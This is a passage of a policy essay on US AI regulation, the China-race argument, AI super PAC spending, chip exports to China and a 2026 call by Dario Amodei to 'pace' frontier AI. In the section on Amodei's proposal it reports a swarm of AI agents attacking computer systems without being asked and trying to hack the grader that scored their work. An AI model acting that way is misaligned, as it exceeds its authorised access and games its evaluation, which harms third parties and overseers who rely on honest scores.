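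Liability could slow developers even though a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Each law lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about it, and none shields the company from other lawsuits. Someone injured in an AI-assisted attack could sue for ordinary negligence and cite a published safety promise that the developer had failed to keep. Before approving a release, a careful general counsel might therefore want to check every sentence of the framework against what the engineers did. Liability also gives the company a reason to promise less, which would reduce both the delay and the law's value.

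In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued more broadly that proposals like those in California and New York required "complex, costly administrative processes" whose burden outside the state far outweighed any local benefit. They wrote in early September 2025, before either governor had signed, when New York's bill still included penalties of up to $30 million and the bar on releases. Their description fits that bill better than the law New York enacted.

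Opponents have more evidence for their third worry, that modest laws lead to stricter ones. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. California dropped the idea, and New York had removed a similar requirement from its bill. Illinois then enacted one that begins in 2028, two years earlier than California had thought feasible. Alexander had predicted that audits would be among the next demands, so his 2 percent already includes a guess at their cost. New York's regulator can also add reporting requirements without going back to the legislature, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. Supporters say openly that they want more. Ziosi writes that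 SB 53 "should not" be the final chapter, and that California will have to respond to the possibility of AI taking over AI research.

The annual audit in the Illinois law will probably be the most troublesome requirement in the three laws. An auditor must understand frontier safety and have no financial tie to the developer, and Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Accountants may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. But the audit only checks compliance and does not have to precede a release. A developer that could not find an auditor in time would risk a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation but could keep training and selling its models.

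The legal definition of a frontier model could also become a burden as larger training runs push more models past 10^26 operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would impose unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. For now, the revenue threshold protects small companies from most of the duties. Starting in 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and an update could bring more companies under the law or exempt some.

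A defender of the China argument can therefore accept the estimate for SB 53 and still oppose the law as a precedent, but none of this shows that the present laws delay developers by months. The objection about precedent depends on a forecast of what legislatures will do, and so far they have moved in both directions. Illinois added audits, while New York gave up its power to block a release.

### Colorado's law and the cost to users

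Colorado's AI Act of 2024 might have placed a larger burden on the economy than these laws, because most of the work would have fallen on the schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI. They would have had to review their AI systems for discrimination every year and tell people what information the AI relied on and how it worked.

A frontier law makes a handful of very rich companies pay for each model or each year, while the cost of a law like Colorado's grows with the number of users, many of them small. That could slow adoption in ways that more compute would not offset. According to Astral Codex Ten, small organisations might give up on AI, and some start-ups might fail before they found customers. In other markets, one large company with good lawyers might become the accepted "standard of care", leaving buyers afraid to choose anyone else.

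AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* roughly estimates that a similar measure, California's AB 1018, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years and the whole economy billions to low trillions of dollars. None of these figures deserves much weight, because they came from asking four large language models, the answers varied widely, and the total probably includes more companies than the bill would have covered. But the comparison with frontier laws doesn't depend on precise numbers. If ten thousand firms each spent $2 million over a decade, the total would be $20 billion, compared with $1.25 billion if five frontier developers each spent $25 million a year on testing. An expense of $200,000 a year might lead a clinic to do without AI, but a frontier developer would hardly notice it.

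People who worry that China will adopt AI faster than America therefore had a better reason to oppose Colorado's law than SB 53. But Colorado replaced its law before anyone could measure how many organisations it would have deterred from using AI.

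## Paid campaigns, chip sales and the interests behind the argument

In August 2025, a month after the Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

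Much of the money came from people with businesses that state AI laws could affect. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, based on federal filings, that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. Their venture capital firm had campaigned against SB 1047. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Other donors include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. *The Influence Machine*, a critical newsletter essay, quotes Transformer's report that Chris Lehane, who signed OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House, had input into the group's creation. OpenAI replied that he had no part in the group's legal strategy, which does not contradict Transformer's report. OpenAI began publicly distancing itself from the group in May 2026.

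### A script about China

Leading the Future has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. When the group launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising for federal rather than state regulation. Its executive director, Nathan Leamer, told the New York Post that the main consequence of "doomerism" about AI was that "America will fall behind in the global AI race".

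In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI was also paying social media influencers to talk about China. She learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, pitched her a deal. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes her findings. Agencies offered sums such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the goal was to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being.

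IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises Lorenz's report that the campaign had two phases. In the first, influencers praised American AI in ordinary posts about family life or personal productivity. In the second, agencies encouraged them to warn that Chinese AI threatened American jobs, data privacy and national security, perhaps while cooking or looking after children. One sample script ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency was looking for creators with left-leaning audiences, particularly women who posted about lifestyle and family. Some creators declined because they were uncomfortable with the focus on China.

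Some posts in the first phase were labeled as advertising, but not always in a way that made clear who was paying. A viewer might therefore have known that a video was an ad without knowing that it came from a group with ties to AI investors. Even someone who traced a video to Build American AI could not have looked up a full list of the nonprofit's donors.

Someone on "Team USA" could easily support a law like SB 53, so the script does not make the case for the group's policies. If twenty influencers work from the same script, a viewer may also think they reached the same conclusion independently, when one organisation has paid them all.

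### What the money bought in the midterms

Leading the Future's main rival is Public First, a network that backs candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded its parent organisation, Public First Action. Each network has one super PAC supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, most of it before the general election. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. The table gives Sataua's figures for that race, which are slightly higher, and for several close general-election races.

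| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| Same | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
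| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Same | Public First, for Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Neither network's spending reliably won close races. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival on Bores, and he still lost. Leading the Future kept Bores, a prominent advocate of regulation, out of Congress, but the winner of the primary, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent used the industry's support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. In October, even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics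 was clearly not working.

A super PAC can claim a high success rate by backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Some of the spending may have influenced lawmakers before anyone voted. According to an analysis on the forum LessWrong, cited in *The Influence Machine*, Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores. AI policy contacts in Washington told the analysis's author that members of Congress were being advised to avoid pro-safety positions. These are anonymous accounts from one side of the dispute. If they are accurate, the group could lose most of its close races and still discourage regulation.

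The results are weak evidence of what voters thought of the China argument, because Leading the Future did not use it consistently. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that one of the network's ads promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, for supporting technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI. Bores had written the kind of law that the argument is used to oppose, but the network's ads against him were about immigration. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, whose software they linked to deportations, although Palantir's co-founder Lonsdale was one of the network's donors. Voters also had more local concerns. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) suggests that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win.

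### Selling chips to the rival

We can test whether people believe an argument by seeing whether they apply it when it goes against their interests. David Sacks, the White House's "AI and crypto czar" in 2025, strongly opposed AI safety regulation but also worked to loosen controls on chip exports. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, lobbied for permission to sell advanced chips to China, although in 2023 its own Senate witness had appealed to the American lead. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that opposing safety regulation to protect that lead is inconsistent with supporting chip sales, because the sales would shrink the lead far more than any safety law under discussion.

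*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, published in October 2025 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected how much new AI compute the United States and China would each acquire in 2026, depending on whether the United States allowed sales of the B30A to China. The B30A was a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's best, the B300, at about half the price.

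| Scenario for 2026 | New American compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 |
| No sales, smuggling continues | 11.2 to 11.7 |
| Conservative sales | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Baseline sales | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Aggressive sales by all American chip companies | 1.6, or China ahead by 1.1 |

Alexander rounds the second row to 10 and the fourth to 2. The ranges depend on whether manufacturers could make extra chips for China or would have to take them from other customers.

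The institute expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026, with three-quarters of those not sold to China going to American buyers. With no sales to China, American buyers would get 5.17 million, or 31 times the 167,000 that the institute expected Chinese companies to make. Smugglers would add another 276,000 to China's supply if they obtained the same share of American production as in 2024. That is only 4 percent of American output, but it would more than double China's supply and reduce the ratio to 11.7. In the baseline case, China would buy 45 percent of the chips that Nvidia had planned to make, or nearly 2 million B300 equivalents.

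The institute wants tighter export controls, so it has a position to defend. It extrapolated its smuggling estimate from a single year, and its ratios depend heavily on how many chips China can make. If Chinese production were twice as high as projected, the ratio measuring the American advantage without sales or smuggling would be about 15 instead of 31. Large-scale sales would still reduce that advantage sharply.

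Trump refused to allow the B30A. But Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that in December 2025 he let Nvidia sell the older H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25 percent surcharge. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that without sales or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The estimates vary mainly with Chinese demand and with how well developers can use a faster, less precise form of arithmetic that the newest American chips support.

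The government limited sales. By May 2026 it had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy H200s, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had shipped. Each company could buy up to 75,000, for a total of about 750,000, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. By the institute's October figures, that many H200s would have the processing power of roughly 198,000 B300s. If smuggling continued, they would reduce the American advantage from 11.7 to about 8. The Carnegie Endowment likewise argues that selling China a few hundred thousand of these chips is very different from selling it several million.

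The same rule of thumb, that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, can be used to compare the effects of chip sales and frontier AI laws. A fall in the ratio from 11.7 to 2.4, as in the milder baseline case, would shorten the US lead by 8 to 16 months. Delivering all 750,000 licensed H200s would shorten it by two to four months, and a law that added 1 percent to training costs would shorten it by two to three days. The comparison exaggerates the immediate effect of chip sales, because the projections count only one year's new chips and both countries already have others. But the difference is so large that anyone who opposes SB 53 for fear of losing the lead in models has a much stronger reason to oppose large chip sales.

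### The case for selling

Supporters of exports reply that selling American chips keeps China dependent on American technology. They argue that if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, they will buy less from Huawei, leaving it with less money and experience to help it catch up, whereas export controls give Huawei a protected market. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, defended an earlier policy of selling China only Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, which might preserve some dependence without selling China the best hardware.

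The institute answers that Huawei lacks the equipment to make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing many Chinese ones. The institute also expects Beijing to guarantee customers for Huawei whatever Washington does. Alexander adds that China has often bought foreign technology while learning to make its own. As for second-rate chips, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*.

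Beijing's behaviour gives each side some support. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, apparently to encourage companies to use domestic ones, and in 2026 Beijing's security concerns helped delay the H200s. These decisions suggest that Chinese officials, like Nvidia, believe American imports could hold back Chinese chipmakers, but also that they won't let the country become as dependent on American chips as supporters of exports hope. The institute's alternative explanation for the 2025 bans was that Beijing was holding out for better chips.

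AI Frontiers proposes a compromise in which the United States would sell China only chips no better than those China can already make in commercial quantities, and would limit the number sold. American companies could then compete with Huawei without helping Chinese developers benefit from each new American design. This would keep much of the benefit claimed for exports while reducing the American lead less, though Nvidia would earn less than it would from selling its better chips.

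Someone can consistently favour chip sales and oppose safety laws if by "winning" they mean that the world builds on American hardware. But they then need to explain how a law requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework would help Huawei sell chips. If they instead take "winning" to mean having the best models when they discuss safety laws, they also need to account for how chip sales would affect that lead.

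Nvidia has a financial interest in exports to China, though a smaller one than it used to have. Bloomberg Government wrote that approval of the exports could win back billions of dollars in business, but by May 2026 China accounted for only about 5 percent of the company's revenue.

### Anthropic's interests

Anthropic also warns about China and could benefit commercially from the policies it recommends. When it gave $20 million to Public First Action in February, it listed chip export controls among the policies it wanted to promote, along with transparency rules and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). When it gave another $20 million in July, it called the lead of the United States and its allies "tenuous" and repeated its call for tighter export controls and action against distillation (Anthropic, 2026).

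Export controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to train and run models that compete with Claude. They could also make it easier for Anthropic to buy chips, since manufacturers with limited capacity would not have to divide it between American and Chinese customers. Stopping distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in its models. Domestic regulation could also help the company if it already does most of what the law requires and its rivals do not. Anthropic denies acting for its own benefit and argues that good regulation would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

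Anthropic's gifts came with the condition that Public First Action could not use them to influence elections, but $40 million for education and policy work may free other donations for campaigns. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which could spend it on elections.

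Public First Action, like Build American AI, doesn't have to name all its donors. It said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (see Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). *The Influence Machine* found that the group had passed at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors to super PACs, although it campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as part of one problem and counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms.

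Opponents of regulation make a similar complaint about philanthropists. The New York Post publicised a report in which the conservative Bull Moose Project claimed that a network of donors around the former Facebook executive Dustin Moskovitz had given more than $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. That total is hard to compare with Leading the Future's budget because it includes much more than election spending. Pixel Envy, which criticises both camps, points out that the same Post article quoted Leamer without saying who funded his group.

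Anthropic's positions on China are easier to reconcile than Sacks's. On the figures above, strict export controls could add months to the US lead, while disclosure laws would shorten it by days. But Anthropic has also said that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. That could cause a much longer delay, which would matter more if the lead is tenuous. Anthropic can answer that a model dangerous enough to block justifies the delay, but it then has to weigh that danger against the danger of losing the lead to China, as its opponents do.

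### How much an interest should count

A statement is weaker evidence when the speaker has a financial interest in it, because the speaker might have made it even if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a proposed rule would end America's lead, and a company subject to the rule says that it would. If the company had a 95 percent chance of saying so if it were true and a 90 percent chance if it were false, the reader's estimate should rise only to 41 percent. If the claim came instead from an analyst with no financial interest, who had an 80 percent chance of making it if it were true and a 20 percent chance if it were false, the estimate should rise from 40 to 73 percent.

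The company's statement barely changes the estimate, and it doesn't lower it below 40 percent. Similarly, because Build American AI paid influencers, their videos deserve almost no weight, but the payments don't show that China is harmless. Anthropic's gain from export controls also doesn't make the Institute for Progress's arithmetic wrong.

An interested party's failure to provide evidence can still weaken its argument. A company that would benefit from defeating a rule, and that knows its own release schedule, could estimate how many weeks the rule would delay its releases. OpenAI's 2025 submission included no such estimate for state AI laws. The company may not have done the calculation, but if it had found a delay of several months, it would have had good reason to publish the figure.

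## The September 2026 call to slow AI and the answers from Trump and Beijing

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked companies and governments to slow AI development, including at Anthropic, the company he runs. He accepted most of the China argument and tried to design a slowdown that would address it.

In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he complained of unsafe practices and thought people underestimated what AI could do. About 100 million people saw the posts, according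 to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Amodei published his essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", four days after Coxon resigned.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was an incident that alarmed him, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm with the same aims could have caused a catastrophe.

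Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, not that they should halt training. He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Shyam Sankar of Palantir had asked the Senate that year what would be different at the end of a six-month pause. Amodei's answer in 2026 was that researchers could now study models capable of deception and cyberattacks, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

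His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.
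3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's, and take seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. He considers the evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would also let American companies that distrust one another check that the others were complying.

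### Making the lead pay for the delay

The essay sets a limit on the second step. As Bauschard reports it, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, and that China would move ahead if they slowed any further. Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world.

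Amodei accepted that the delay would be real, that China would not choose to match it, that America's lead was limited and that losing it would be terrible. He therefore proposed slowing China down without its consent. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, crack down on smuggling and the remote use of data centres abroad, and act against distillation. Done well, he wrote, these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The United States could then use part of the larger lead to work on safety.

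The American lead after a slowdown would equal the current lead, minus the American delay, plus any delay the controls impose on China. Amodei estimates that the current lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If it is 12 months and American companies take one extra year, they would finish level with China even if the controls did nothing. If it is 6 months and they take two extra years, the controls would have to delay Chinese developers by 18 months for the two countries to finish level, and by 24 months for the United States to keep its current lead.

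The timelines also don't match, because Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months but expected the controls to widen the lead over 3 to 5 years. A ban on new chip sales does not remove the chips that Chinese companies already own, so its effect builds slowly. American companies that slowed sharply in the first year would be using up the lead they already had.

The plan works better if the slowdown is gentle. If American companies advanced at three-quarters of their normal speed for four years, they would gain a year for safety work, and their lead would shrink by three months each year instead of twelve months at once. It would not shrink at all if export controls also held China to three-quarters speed. That would be hard to achieve, though slower American releases would help by leaving less to copy. Stopping distillation could also work faster than stopping chip sales. But Amodei's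 two largest fears, runaway self-improvement and a swarm within a year, are reasons to slow sharply and soon.

### The support from rival companies

Rivals backed him within days. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. It had postponed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) also names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as supporters.

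None of these endorsements committed a company to a date or a length of delay. They still matter for the China argument because OpenAI's chief executive was now willing to consider giving up some of the American lead, which the company had told the White House only 18 months earlier was narrow and shrinking.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race for market share was likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but did not want Amodei or the industry to set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can benefit when everyone slows down together because it keeps its lead. This doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, and a rule enforced by a government would address much of Karpf's concern. Chinese officials had a similar reason to be suspicious of the plan, since it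 came from the leading country.

### Trump's refusal

Trump answered the next day, during a trip to Ireland. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters, and "frankly I want to keep it that way." He also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, and that he thought winning would itself help with the risks.

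Trump's version of the argument is much weaker than the one Amodei had tried to answer. "Whoever wins, wins" implies that the race has a finish line, which careful proponents such as Prasad and Welch do not assume. Trump also did not explain how a lead over China would protect Americans from an American system that its developer could not control. The swarm that frightened Amodei came from OpenAI, one of the companies giving the United States its lead.

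On 14 September Trump raised a different objection, calling the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "The robots are not going to be taking over the ..." he said. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". He also asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Huang, who also thought the risks were overblown, had an obvious interest in the outcome because Amodei's plan would have ended Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China.

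David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would protect it from newer competitors. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's theory that the same rules would bankrupt the leading companies. Sacks made a better argument when he said that a company could face enormous lawsuits if its model carried out a damaging cyberattack, so it had selfish reasons to be careful and could slow down without a law.

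Sacks wrote that he supported a company's decision to hold back "if the unreleased models are scary enough", but told companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is a strange concession from someone who fears China, because a month's delay sets the United States back just as far whether the company chose it or the government ordered it. Sacks could reply that a company can end a voluntary delay as soon as a Chinese rival gets close, while a law takes time to repeal, but that is a reason to write an exit into the law.

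### Containment or a gift

Chinese state media objected to the half of the plan that Trump ignored. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector". The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) quotes Global Times as calling the true agenda an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

The Chinese foreign ministry was more restrained. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, wanted all parties to work together on AI and said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The head of China's Ministry of State Security, who did not rule out cooperation either, had recently called for a faster start on a system for managing AI security risks.

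Stan also presents a commerce ministry statement about American "technological hegemony" as a reply to the essay. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) dates the ministry's comments to some days earlier, in response to American accusations about distillation. The foreign ministry's remarks are therefore better evidence of how the Chinese government reacted to Amodei's plan.

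Global Times interviewed three Chinese experts. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei admits that pacing AI worldwide will require China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models to widen the American lead. Any defender of the plan has to answer that objection. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models and would benefit from the restrictions.

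In the United States, Leavy called the same plan a gift to China. If the spread of open-weight models decides the race, a slowdown at American companies gives Chinese developers more time to win it. Tighter chip controls would have little effect on models users have already downloaded. According to the BBC, as quoted in Global Times, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought the plan would stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic.

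The plan can hardly be both a gift to China and an effective scheme to contain it, but the slowdown fits the first description and the chip controls fit the second. If Washington required American companies to slow down but kept selling chips to China, China would gain. If it tightened the controls and nobody slowed down, China would fall further behind, but the world would get no extra time to work on safety. Amodei's case depends on the United States doing both, and he has no control over either decision.

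### Can the plan win China's cooperation?

A government might agree to a safety measure even with a country that is trying to hold it back, depending largely on how much it would have to give up. A hotline for reporting accidents requires almost no sacrifice and does not change who is ahead. Shared testing methods require a little more, because they may reveal what a country's models can do. A joint limit on how fast models improve requires far more from the country in second place, because it would be agreeing to stay behind.

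Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety could look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier compute. Part of the answer came later in September, when Xi Jinping visited the United States and the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents despite American export controls. Amodei welcomed the hotline in November. The two governments did not agree to slow AI development. This is roughly what one would expect if Beijing accepts safety measures that require little sacrifice but refuses those that would lock in an American lead.

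*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It proposes using the threat of "throttling" China's progress to get a mutual deal. The United States could tighten controls to bring China into talks, but would then have to be willing to make concessions. Amodei wanted to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls". But export controls give Beijing no reason to agree if it expects them to stay whatever it does.

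Amodei could answer that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear a rogue swarm of agents. It would attack computers in Shanghai as readily as in Chicago, so they might accept limits without getting anything in return. He could also say that a country far behind has less to lose from a freeze than one about to take the lead. Both arguments are possible, but the second holds only if Chinese leaders think they cannot catch up. If they think the controls will fail in a few years, they would do better to wait than to agree to a freeze.

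A large American lead also carries risks. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects before the advantage became permanent. Prasad and Welch had worried that China might make a similar decision if it briefly caught up. In both cases, Chinese leaders would act because they expected their position to worsen, which is what Amodei's plan is meant to bring about.

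Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control, but treating the same systems as obedient weapons of the state when he turns to China. The charge is only partly fair, because Amodei considered both outcomes for China. He argued that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI, and that *even if they avoided it* they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He gave less attention to the possibility that American companies would stay ahead and lose control themselves, in which case the wider lead would not have helped the United States.

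Verification would be hard even if the two governments wanted a deal. METR's staff inside Anthropic may convince Washington that the company is keeping its word, but Beijing has little reason to trust an American organisation. No American company is likely to give Chinese inspectors the same access to its newest model that an employee has. IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing AI dialogue to write guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification methods. That work could start while they still disagree about chips, and without it neither side could check a later agreement.

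### The White House accord

On 29 September, after Xi's visit, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to the White House and announced an executive order and a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which six companies signed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. As a senator in 2023, Vance had been inclined to agree with Musk about a pause.

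Amodei saw part of his own plan in the accord, which he said advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The White House had adopted a version of his first step without the legal requirement he wanted, and had left out the limits on speed. It sent mixed signals on the third step. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had turned down such calls despite the progress at the summit, days after his government had agreed to the hotline.

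Audits and internal controls take time, so the accord could also reduce American companies' lead. The administration evidently found that acceptable as long as companies could decide how much of their lead to give up. Its disagreement with Amodei was at least as much about compelling companies as about China.

### Public opinion and the bills in Congress

Even before the swarm incident, most Americans preferred safety rules to faster AI development. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*, a 2025 Gallup survey, found that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules. Gallup did the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, chaired by Eric Schmidt, who opposed the 2023 pause. People may be less willing to accept a delay if they are told how many months it would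 last and who might use that time to catch up.

Garekar wrote in mid-September that the public was souring on AI and data centres and that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act before the midterms. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire published. Their complaints were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. The results show that "we need this to beat China" was not enough to win over people who had to live next to the buildings, but they are weak evidence of how voters felt about testing frontier models.

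The Democrats' victory gave safety bills a better chance. By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October.

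| Proposal | What sets it apart | Where delay could come from |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | An order blocking a model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Waiting for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The speed limit itself |
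| Anthropic's draft | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model | A court order |

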